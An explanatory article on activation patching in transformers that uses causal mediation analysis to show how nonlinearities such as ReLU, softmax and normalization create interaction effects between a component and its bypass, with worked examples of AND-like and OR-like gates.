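# How nonlinearities in transformers make a component's effect depend on the input and on other components

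## How is the effect of one component inside a transformer measured?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. They take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each possible next token. They compute these probabilities with many components, mainly attention heads and MLP layers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what these components do. Their standard experiment is an intervention, in which they replace one component's activation (the vector of numbers it outputs on a given prompt), let the rest of the model run, and record how the final output changes.

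When researchers replace part of a transformer and record how the output changes, the change usually depends on more than the part they replaced. An attention head can have a large effect on one prompt and little on another, or matter only when some other head is active. This happens because transformers are nonlinear in several places: the softmax inside attention, the normalization steps, the activation functions in MLP layers and the final softmax. To say how large the dependence is, we need to define exactly what the experiment measures, which requires some of the architecture and some of the theory of causal mediation.

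### Additive writes, nonlinear reads

The model starts by turning each token into a vector. From then on every token position carries one running vector, the residual stream, and layers change the stream only by adding to it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions, which in simplified notation are

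$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{in}} + \sum_i \text{Head}_i(x_{\text{in}}), \qquad x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The bare $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{mid}}$ on the right-hand sides are the skip connections, which carry the stream past the heads and the MLP layer unchanged. An attention head scores how well the current position matches itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

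In modern models, a normalization step comes before each of these. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score $z_i$, called a logit, for each token $i$ in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits to probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Researchers often record the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus a wrong token's logit.

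Every component adds its output vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a fixed matrix times the normalized final stream. Once the normalization factor is fixed, the logits can therefore be split into a separate direct contribution from each component. But a component also affects the logits indirectly, through all the later components that read the stream, and those reads are nonlinear. In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt considers what happens when someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer. The stream at later layers does not simply equal the old stream plus $v$, because every later MLP layer and head receives a different input and writes a different vector. Hewitt attributes most of this difference to the MLP nonlinearity and the normalization, and some to attention, which also brings in information from other positions. He grants that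 adding vectors to the stream often changes behaviour in the intended way, but treats this as an empirical finding about trained models rather than something the architecture guarantees.

The effects of individual components don't always add up to their combined effect. Suppose two components each write 1 along the same direction of the residual stream, and a later component squares the total it reads there, as a simple stand-in for the real nonlinearities. Either write alone produces an output of 1, but both together produce 4. The first component therefore adds 1 to the output when the second is absent and 3 when it is present.

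### Swapping activations between two prompts

The crudest way to test a component is to set its output to zero. This destroys all the information the output carried, which can include several different facts about the prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum.

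Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. Then they run it on the Colosseum prompt, replace one part's activation with the saved one, and compare the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Both prompts are in English and need a location to complete them, so a change in the output suggests that the patched part handles the landmark's identity. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would identify parts that track the language.

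Patching uses a clean input, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted input, a matched prompt that does not. A standard task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to corrupt this prompt is to swap the two names' roles, which keeps the repetition of a name but changes the right answer. Another is to use three different names, which removes the repetition. These corruptions reveal different parts of the model because patching can only detect parts whose activations differ between the two prompts.

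The swap can also go in either direction:

- Denoising patches a clean activation into the corrupted run. It tests whether the clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- Noising patches a corrupted activation into the clean run. It tests whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are not mirror images of each other, and much of what follows is about the gap between them.

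They also describe an invented circuit in which an early head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron (a single unit inside an MLP layer) combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising only the neuron, by patching its clean activation into a corrupted run, brings "Prize" back even though the early head is still corrupted. This happens because the saved activation comes from a full clean run, in which everything upstream of the neuron was also clean. The effects of parts at different depths therefore overlap. In a chain where one part acts only through the next, each shows the whole effect, so adding them counts it twice even if the model is perfectly linear.

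### Four runs, and what separates them

Epidemiologists and social scientists use causal mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to patching in transformers. The treatment is the change from corrupted to clean input, the mediator is the patched component, and the outcome is a measure of the model's output, such as the logit difference.

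A mediator's bypass is everything that carries the input change past it. For an attention head, the bypass is the skip connection and the other heads in the same layer, and for an MLP layer it is only the skip connection. In models such as Pythia, which apply attention and the MLP to the same input in parallel, a head's bypass also includes the MLP in its layer. We write $h$ for what the mediator adds to the stream and $r$ for what arrives through the bypass, each taken over all token positions. All later computation takes the sum $r + h$ as its input, so the output is a function $\Phi(r, h)$.

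The skip connection gives every mediator a bypass. It always carries the incoming stream past the layer, so information about the input reaches later layers by a route that the patch does not change. In a plain chain of layers with one part per layer and no skip connections, replacing a layer's output would replace everything the later layers receive, leaving nothing from the original input to combine with the patch.

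Two possible inputs and two possible mediator values give four runs. Let $a$ be the clean input, $a'$ the corrupted one, and $M(a)$ and $M(a')$ the mediator's activations on them. The last column shows the outputs for the squaring toy example, where the mediator and the bypass each contribute 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted.

| Run | Input | Mediator | Output as a function | Toy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
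| $Y(a')$ | corrupted | corrupted | $\Phi(r', h')$ | 0 |
| $Y(a', M(a))$, denoising | corrupted | clean | $\Phi(r', h)$ | 1 |
| $Y(a, M(a'))$, noising | clean | corrupted | $\Phi(r, h')$ | 1 |
| $Y(a)$ | clean | clean | $\Phi(r, h)$ | 4 |

In the two patched runs, the components after the patch recompute their activations from the mixture they receive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define four effects from these runs, along with the total effect:

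- The total effect, $\text{TE} = Y(a) - Y(a')$, is the full difference between the clean and corrupted outputs.
- The pure indirect effect, $\text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, is the change when only the mediator becomes clean. Denoising measures this.
- The pure direct effect, $\text{PDE} = Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')$, is the change when everything except the mediator takes the clean input.
- The natural indirect effect, $\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$, is the output lost when only the mediator becomes corrupted. Noising measures this.
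- The interaction between the mediator and its bypass is $\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$.

"Direct" here means "not through the mediator". Interpretability researchers also use "direct effect" for a different quantity: the part of a component's contribution to the logits that does not pass through later layers.

Two identities connect the five. For the first, add PIE and INT:

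$$\begin{aligned}\text{PIE} + \text{INT} &= [Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')] \\ &\quad + [Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')] \\ &= Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) = \text{NIE}.\end{aligned}$$

The terms $Y(a', M(a))$ and $Y(a')$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, and drop out. Adding PDE to the result gives the second identity:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT} &= [Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))] + [Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a')] \\ &= Y(a) - Y(a') = \text{TE}.\end{aligned}$$

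The proof uses only arithmetic on four numbers, so it holds for any network, for any single pair of prompts, and for averages over many pairs. The architecture determines whether INT is zero. INT is zero exactly when noising and denoising give the same result, as they must if everything downstream of the mediator is linear.

In the toy case, PIE is $1 - 0 = 1$, PDE is $1 - 0 = 1$, INT is $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$ and NIE is $4 - 1 = 3$. The mediator's measured effect is therefore a quarter of the total under denoising and three quarters under noising. The two differ because of the cross term in $(r+h)^2 = r^2 + h^2 + 2rh$, where $r^2$ is the PDE, $h^2$ is the PIE and $2rh$ is the interaction. Noising the mediator removes both $h^2$ and $2rh$. Noising only the bypass removes $r^2$ and $2rh$, which also lowers the output by 3. The two reductions sum to 6, more than the total effect of 4, because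 both include the cross term.

INT can also be negative. If the two patched runs had each scored 3, PIE would be 3, INT would be $-2$ and the effect measured by noising would be only 1. The next section explains which nonlinearities produce which sign (AND-like when both parts are needed, OR-like when either can replace the other) and how the size of INT follows from the curvature of the downstream function.

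### Who owns the interaction?

INT equals the mediator's effect with a clean bypass minus its effect with a corrupted bypass. It also equals the bypass's effect with a clean mediator minus its effect with a corrupted mediator. The four numbers give no reason to prefer either reading, so assigning INT to the mediator or to the bypass is a convention. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026), a statistics paper, lists the two corresponding ways to split a total effect. One pairs the pure direct effect with an indirect effect that includes the interaction, and the other pairs the pure indirect effect with a direct effect that includes it. The two splits give the same direct and indirect effects when there is no interaction on the additive scale, and generally give different ones otherwise.

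In the extreme case, the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates certain proteins in the body and then attacks the disease jointly with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone. The run with both scores 1 for recovery and the other three score 0, so PIE and PDE are both zero and INT is 1. A researcher who only denoised would conclude that the proteins do nothing, while one who only noised would attribute the entire cure to them.

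The choice of reference point also matters. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, build a model in which smoking raises blood pressure, and heart disease is the product of smoking and blood pressure. When the effect is split into PDE and NIE, the harm from going from no smoking to one unit comes entirely through blood pressure, but the benefit of going back to none is entirely direct. They call this a paradox and propose alternative measures that add up many small local effects between one level and the other.

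In patching, relabelling the prompts turns one experiment into the other. If the corrupted prompt is called "clean" and the clean one "corrupted", the new PIE is the old NIE with its sign reversed. INT does not change, because its formula is symmetric in $a$ and $a'$. The total effect changes sign, so an interaction that previously had the same sign as the total effect now has the opposite sign.

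### One name for two quantities

The term "natural indirect effect" is not used consistently in this literature. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines it as the change in outcome when the treatment stays at its reference level and the mediator moves to the value it would have under treatment. In the notation used here, that is $Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$, the PIE. His natural direct effect is the PDE. What this text calls the NIE appears in his paper only as the indirect effect of the reverse transition, from treatment to reference, with its sign flipped. He proves that the total effect equals the direct effect of the forward transition minus the indirect effect of the reverse transition. In a linear system, reversing the transition only changes the sign of the indirect effect, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

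The separate treatment of the interaction comes from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whose *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (2013) shows that what researchers often take as the indirect effect splits into a "pure" indirect effect and a mediated interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow his convention on the grounds that noising is the more common experiment, and this text does the same. Others call the undivided quantity the "total" indirect effect. The patching experiments have no settled names either, and Heimersheim and Nanda list "causal tracing", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation" among the terms in use. When a study reports an "indirect effect", the safest way to tell which quantity it means is to check which prompt the model was running on when the researchers patched it.

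The names would matter less if INT were reliably small. In their 2020 study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues assumed that it was, which was nearly true for their prompts. A later section covers how far this holds for other tasks.

### Why all four runs are available

Medical researchers can't measure two of the four quantities. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. A randomized trial measures the average outcome with and without the drug. Measuring the noised quantity $Y(a, M(a'))$ would require giving a patient the drug while making them take exactly as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Researchers can fix one aspirin dose for everybody, but to learn how much a particular patient would take without the drug, they have to observe that patient without it. Pearl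 notes that testing the same people with and without the drug is rarely feasible.

Statisticians therefore assume cross-world independence. Roughly, this means that a patient's outcome under one treatment at a given mediator level is independent of the mediator level the same patient would have under the other treatment. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) points out that no experiment can enforce this assumption and no data can refute it, because the two quantities arise from conflicting interventions on one person. Andrews and Didelez, in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020), also find that it cannot be verified, even in principle, without other assumptions that are just as problematic.

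With a neural network, researchers can observe both "worlds" for the same prompt pair. They can run the network on the corrupted prompt, save the mediator's activation, and then run the network on the clean prompt. The first run does not affect the second, so they can compute INT directly for each pair without an independence assumption. This takes modest compute. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 attention heads. One clean and one corrupted run supply the saved activations for all of them, and each head then needs one noised and one denoised run, for a total of 290 runs per prompt pair.

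The method requires a real corrupted prompt. Some researchers replace a component's activation with zero or with its average over a dataset, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues observe that no input produces such an average. If no input $a'$ produces the replacement value, there is no corrupted run to compare against, and PIE and INT are undefined. The experiment still measures how much output the model loses, but it can't show how much of that loss is due to interaction.

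## When does a nonlinearity produce AND-like interaction, and when OR-like?

INT is the mediator's effect with a clean bypass minus its effect with a corrupted one. Each effect is itself a difference, so INT is a second difference. Just as an ordinary difference reflects a function's slope, a second difference reflects how much that slope changes. The sign and size of INT therefore depend on how the function downstream of the mediator curves.

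### The product term

Statistics textbooks introduce interaction with a model that has one product in it. Let $X$ stand for the bypass and $M$ for the mediator, each a single number:

$$Y = b_1 X + b_2 M + b_3 XM.$$

Suppose the change from corrupted to clean input moves $X$ from $x'$ to $x$ and $M$ from $m'$ to $m$. In the second difference, every $b_1$ and $b_2$ term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

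$$\text{INT} = b_3\,(xm - x'm - xm' + x'm') = b_3\,(x - x')(m - m').$$

For example, suppose $b_1 = 2$, $b_2 = 1$ and $b_3 = 0.5$, and that $X$ is 0 when corrupted and 2 when clean, while $M$ is 1 when corrupted and 4 when clean. The output is 1 with both corrupted, 4 with only the mediator clean, 6 with only the bypass clean, and 12 with both clean. INT is $12 - 4 - 6 + 1 = 3$, which equals $0.5 \times 2 \times 3$. Raising $b_1$ or $b_2$ would increase the separate effects but leave INT at 3.

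Kawakami and Tian use a version in which the mediator responds to the treatment with a constant slope $\alpha$, so $m - m' = \alpha(x - x')$ on average and INT becomes $b_3\,\alpha\,(x - x')^2$. Doubling the change in the treatment quadruples INT but only doubles the contributions of $b_1$ and $b_2$, so in this version interaction makes up a larger share of the total effect when the two inputs are further apart.

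VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, show that when two exposures are each either present or absent, the coefficient on their product equals the second difference of the four risks. They call the interaction super-additive if this is positive and sub-additive if it is negative. In their lung cancer example, the risk was 0.0011 with neither exposure, 0.0067 with asbestos alone, 0.0095 with smoking alone and 0.0450 with both. The second difference is 0.0450 − 0.0067 − 0.0095 + 0.0011 = 0.0299, about two thirds of the risk in people with both exposures.

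### From a product to curvature

A transformer's output is a far more complicated function of the residual stream, but the same structure holds, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version. Write $\Psi(z)$ for the output as a function of $z$, the residual stream just after the mediator has added to it. Let $\delta_M$ be the mediator's clean activation minus its corrupted one, and let $\delta_B$ be the same difference for the bypass. Let $z'$ be the stream in the corrupted run. The streams in the four runs are then $z'$, $z' + \delta_M$, $z' + \delta_B$ and $z' + \delta_M + \delta_B$, which are the corners of a parallelogram $P$.

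The proof slides between the corners. Let

$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B), \qquad 0 \le s, t \le 1,$$

so that raising $s$ moves the mediator from corrupted to clean and raising $t$ does the same for the bypass. Then:

1. By definition, $\text{INT} = [g(1,1) - g(0,1)] - [g(1,0) - g(0,0)]$. The first bracket is the NIE and the second is the PIE.
2. Each bracket is a change in $g$ as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, so it equals the integral of the slope $\partial_s g$. Subtracting the brackets gives $\int_0^1 [\partial_s g(s,1) - \partial_s g(s,0)]\,ds$.
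3. The integrand is now the change in that slope as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, which is itself an integral. INT is therefore the double integral, over all $s$ and $t$ between 0 and 1, of the mixed second derivative $\partial^2 g / \partial s\,\partial t$.
4. By the chain rule, that derivative equals $\delta_M^\top \nabla^2\Psi\,\delta_B$. The two changes do not vary with $s$ or $t$, so they come out of the integral.

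The result is

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar H\, \delta_B, \qquad \bar H = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \nabla^2 \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)\,dt\,ds.$$

Here $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along coordinate $i$ changes as coordinate $j$ changes. The matrix $\bar H$ is the average Hessian over the parallelogram. In the squaring example, the second derivative is 2 everywhere and both changes are 1, so the formula gives $1 \times 2 \times 1 = 2$, which matches the result of the four runs. In the textbook model, $b_3$ is the only nonzero second derivative.

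The formula also limits how large INT can be:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z \in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

The last factor is the largest absolute second derivative along any unit direction at any point in the parallelogram. The bound is low if the mediator changes little, the bypass changes little, or the downstream function is nearly linear, provided the other factors are not large. Vig and colleagues could therefore assume no interaction without much error, because their prompts differed in a single pronoun and so $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ were both small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested how the interaction depends on distance. For six heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, they moved each head's patched activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts if the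 average curvature changes little along the way.

The derivation needs $\Psi$ to have continuous second derivatives. Modern transformers meet this condition because softmax and the usual activation functions, GELU and SiLU, are smooth. Normalization could divide by zero, but in practice models add a small positive constant under the square root, which keeps the division smooth too.

### When the interaction is zero

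Vaidyanathan and colleagues give two conditions that each make INT exactly zero. One is that either the mediator or the bypass does not change between the two inputs. If $\delta_M = 0$, for example, the four corners coincide in pairs and their outputs cancel.

The other condition is that $\Psi$ is additively separable on the parallelogram, meaning that

$$\Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B) = f_M(s) + f_B(t)$$

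for some functions $f_M$ and $f_B$. Affine functions (linear ones plus a constant) satisfy this, but so do some strongly curved ones. Suppose the output is $z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the mediator raises only $z_1$ from 0 to 1, and the bypass raises only $z_2$ from 0 to 1. The four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so INT is 0. The upper bound is 2 in this case, so it can be far from tight. Curvature produces interaction only where it couples the direction in which the mediator moves to the direction in which the bypass moves.

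Some artificial transformers have this property by construction. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, stores each program variable in its own orthogonal part of the residual stream. Patching a variable then affects only the operations that read it, and the patch can interact with the bypass only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the inputs. In 99 of the 129 Tracr programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, INT stayed below $10^{-5}$ in size for every mediator and input pair. Researchers use these compiled models to benchmark circuit-finding methods, and a method could do well on them without having to handle interaction.

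The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because positive and negative curvature can cancel. For example, suppose $\Psi(z) = (z-1)^3$ and two changes each add 1 to a starting value of $z' = 0$. The output is $-1$ with neither change, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so INT is zero even though the function curves almost everywhere. If each change adds 0.5 instead, INT is $-0.75$. A single prompt pair with zero interaction is therefore weak evidence that the downstream function is linear.

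### A kink has no second derivative, but it still interacts

Some models use the activation function ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which is flat below zero and has slope 1 above it. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, $z = 0$, where it does not exist. All of a ReLU's interaction comes from this corner, so averaging the second derivative while ignoring the corner would wrongly give zero interaction.

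The four-run definition gives the right answer because it uses no derivatives. If $z' = -1$ and the mediator and the bypass each add 1, the four outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so INT is 1. The slope changes at only one point, and the second difference includes that change when the mediator and the bypass together move $z$ across the point.

INT depends strongly on the starting value. With the same two additions of 1, INT is 0 for any start at or below $-2$, because even both additions together do not move the input past the kink. It rises to 1 at a start of $-1$ and falls back to 0 at a start of 0, where all four values lie on the straight part. Two components can therefore write the same vectors on two prompts and interact strongly on one but not at all on the other.

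### Floors make AND, ceilings make OR

Logical gates are the extreme cases of AND-like and OR-like interaction. In the table, 0 means a corrupted part and 1 means a clean one. The AND and OR columns are ordinary truth tables, and the formulas above them reproduce those values with one bend each.

| $x$ | $y$ | AND: $\max(0, x+y-1)$ | OR: $\min(1, x+y)$ | Plain sum: $x+y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
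| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **INT** | | **+1** | **−1** | **0** |

The AND function has a floor, and the output rises above it only when both parts are clean, because neither part alone lifts the total above the threshold. The OR function saturates, because either part alone brings the output to its ceiling and the second part then adds nothing.

The same reasoning applies to functions that curve more gradually. Suppose the mediator and the bypass push the downstream function's input in the same direction. Where the function is convex, its slope increases, so a clean bypass shifts the input to a steeper region. The mediator then adds more than it would alone, and INT is positive. Where the function is concave, its slope decreases, so a clean bypass shifts the input to a flatter region. The mediator then adds less, and INT is negative.

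Many functions have both kinds of bend. Take one that is 0 below zero, rises with slope 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Let the two parts push by 0.5 each:

| Starting value | Neither clean | Either one clean | Both clean | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The same two pushes into the same function can be AND-like, additive or OR-like, depending on the starting point. The type of interaction between two components, unlike the type of a logic gate, therefore depends on the prompts as well as on the components.

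### When the two parts push in opposite directions

Consider one neuron that computes $f(w \cdot z)$, where the vector $w$ holds the weights with which it reads the stream. For this neuron the curvature formula reduces to

$$\text{INT} = (w \cdot \delta_M)\,(w \cdot \delta_B)\,\overline{f''},$$

with $\overline{f''}$ the average second derivative over the parallelogram. The sign of INT is the product of three signs. Two vectors that look unrelated in the residual stream count as pushes in the same direction if this neuron's weights give both of them the same sign.

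| | Convex stretch | Concave stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Both push the same way | INT > 0 | INT < 0 |
| They push opposite ways | INT < 0 | INT > 0 |

A simple case of opposition is a ReLU whose input starts at 0, where the clean mediator adds 1 and the clean bypass subtracts 1. The output is 1 when only the mediator is clean and 0 in the other three cases. INT is therefore $-1$, the same as for an OR gate, although a ReLU is convex. But here the bypass blocks the mediator's effect rather than substituting for it.

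A positive INT is ambiguous in the same way. VanderWeele and Knol point out that a positive second difference guarantees an AND pattern (someone who gets the outcome with both causes but not with either one alone) only if neither cause ever prevents the outcome. Suppose the output is 1 when both parts are corrupted, 0 when only the mediator is clean, and 1 in the other two runs. INT is $1 - 0 - 1 + 1 = +1$, the same as for an AND gate, but the output is 1 even when neither part is clean. INT is positive here because the clean mediator lowers the output on its own and the clean bypass cancels that effect.

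For yes-or-no outcomes they give a stricter test that drops this assumption. The risk with both causes must exceed the sum of the two single-cause risks, without adding back the baseline risk. The lung cancer figures pass, with $0.0450 - 0.0095 - 0.0067 = 0.0288$, while the ambiguous example fails, with $1 - 0 - 1 = 0$. A researcher with a neural network can look at the four outputs for each prompt pair. These are worth reporting along with INT, because an average over prompts has a single sign even when the prompts show several different patterns.

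### What noising and denoising each find

Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit to explain AND and OR gates. Parts A and B feed into part C, and only C connects to the output. The researcher patches one part at a time.

| Part patched | AND circuit, denoising | AND circuit, noising | OR circuit, denoising | OR circuit, noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no change | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | no change |
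| B | no change | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | no change |
| C | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
| Parts found | C only | A, B and C | A, B and C | C only |

Denoising A has no effect in an AND circuit because B is still corrupted, and noising A has no effect in an OR circuit because B is still clean. Patching C has an effect in every case because all paths to the output go through it. In the AND circuit, A has a PIE of 0 and an INT of 1, so its NIE is 1. In the OR circuit, A has a PIE of 1 and an INT of $-1$, so its NIE is 0.

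*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. Patching in either direction finds all of an ADDER gate's inputs. The paper sorts a circuit's connections into the three types by comparing what the two directions find.

They also explain what happens when a search algorithm patches parts one after another and leaves each unimportant part patched. Suppose it noises an OR gate with parts A and B. It corrupts A first, and the behaviour doesn't change, so it discards A. When it then corrupts B, both parts are corrupted and the behaviour breaks, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two parts, and which one depends on the search order. Denoising an AND gate one part at a time fails in the same way.

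Few components in real models are perfect AND or OR gates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when researchers ablate a component, backup from other components restores about 70% of its contribution to the logits. Noising therefore reveals only about 30% of the contribution, which can be enough to detect a component with a large effect but not one with a modest effect.

### Counting damage reverses the sign

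INT describes one mediator and everything that bypasses it. Researchers also ablate components together, and for that they need a measure of how the components interact with each other while the rest of the model stays on the clean input. Write $Y(\emptyset)$ for the clean output, $Y(A)$ for the output after ablating component A, and $Y(A,B)$ for the output after ablating both. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the cross-interaction of a pair as the joint loss minus the two separate losses:

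$$\begin{aligned}\text{xINT}(A,B) &= [Y(\emptyset) - Y(A,B)] - [Y(\emptyset) - Y(A)] - [Y(\emptyset) - Y(B)] \\ &= Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A,B) - Y(\emptyset).\end{aligned}$$

The second difference of the same four outputs is $Y(\emptyset) - Y(A) - Y(B) + Y(A,B)$, so xINT is the second difference with its sign reversed. The effect on the two gates is easy to get wrong:

| Ablated from the clean run | Output of AND pair | Output of OR pair |
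|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the separate losses | 2 | 0 |
| Joint loss | 1 | 1 |
| **Second difference** | **+1** | **−1** |
| **xINT** | **−1** | **+1** |

An AND pair is super-additive when a researcher adds clean parts to a corrupted run. The damage from removing its parts is sub-additive, because losing either part already breaks the behaviour and losing the other does no further damage. An OR pair shows the opposite pattern. Its parts are redundant, so the behaviour survives the removal of either one but not both, which makes the damage look super-additive.

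The reversal occurs because an output that needs A or B fails only if both are missing. The damage is therefore AND-like when the output is OR-like, and vice versa. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) gives a formal version of this for input variables that are either left unchanged or masked with a baseline value. Swapping the roles of the masked and unmasked states turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction.

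On the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the year with a number above 32. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated two of the model's early MLP layers. Removing MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, for a sum of 0.891. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than that sum. This difference is their xINT, and its positive sign indicates that the two layers partly compensate for each other. They ablated each layer by replacing its output with an average, which works for xINT because it needs no corrupted run.

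Other recent papers interpret the sign the same way. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a whole group of cooperating heads destroyed far more of a capability than the sum of the separate ablations, and treats this as evidence of redundancy. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) also infer redundancy between IOI heads and their backups, because removing them together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

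Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, interprets it the opposite way. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov took eight groups of three features (directions in the activations identified by a separately trained network), zeroed all seven combinations in each group, and measured the changes in features at a later layer. Removing two features together had about 0.74 times the summed effect of removing each separately, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases. Kendiukhov concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that need several features at once.

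By the truth tables, however, features that stood in for each other would give a ratio above 1, because removing one would do little and removing all would do a lot. A perfect AND gate gives a ratio of 1/2 for two parts and 1/3 for three, while additive parts give 1. Kendiukhov's ratios lie between the AND values and 1. The joint effect almost never exceeded the sum of the individual effects, which is evidence against features backing each other up but doesn't prove that they form AND gates. Ratios below 1 could also arise because one removal already silences a later feature, so a second can't lower it further, or because the study's standardized effect sizes compress large changes.

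A negative xINT can occur without a nonlinearity. In a linear chain where A acts only through B, ablating A, B or both causes the same drop of 1, so xINT is $-1$. INT for a single mediator, by contrast, is zero whenever everything downstream is linear. For components at different depths, a negative xINT indicates that the behaviour depends on both, which could be because something downstream combines them or because one feeds the other.

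### Three or more components

With a larger set, researchers cannot get the joint loss from separate effects and pairs alone. Three components can have an interaction that no pair among them shows. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the joint loss from ablating a set of components is

$$\sum_i \text{NIE}(i) + \sum_{i<j} \text{xINT}(i,j) + \sum_{i<j<k} \text{xINT}(i,j,k) + \cdots,$$

with one sum for each size of subset, up to the whole set. The interaction term of a subset $T$ is an inclusion-exclusion sum over every set $R$ inside it, from the empty set to $T$ itself:

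$$\text{xINT}(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{1 + |T \setminus R|}\, Y(R).$$

Here $|T \setminus R|$ is the number of components in $T$ that the researcher leaves alone.

For three components this is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{xINT}(A,B,C) = {}& Y(\emptyset) - Y(A) - Y(B) - Y(C) \\ &+ Y(A,B) + Y(A,C) + Y(B,C) - Y(A,B,C).\end{aligned}$$

The proof counts the signs on each output in the sum. When some components are ablated and $k$ are left alone, the signs on the output $Y(R)$ add up to $(1-1)^k = 0$, so it cancels. Only the fully clean output and the fully ablated one remain. Each NIE also splits into a PIE and an INT, so a joint ablation mixes the components' pure effects, their interactions with their own bypasses, and their interactions with one another.

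The sign rule for pairs does not carry over to triples:

| | Each single loss | Each pair term | Triple term | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts, all needed (AND) | 1 | −1 | +1 | $3 - 3 + 1 = 1$ |
| Three parts, any one enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | +1 | $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$ |

The triple term is $+1$ for both gates. The highest term is $+1$ for an OR gate of any size, but for an AND gate it is $-1$ when the number of parts is even and $+1$ when it is odd. To tell the gates apart, a researcher also has to look at the lower terms.

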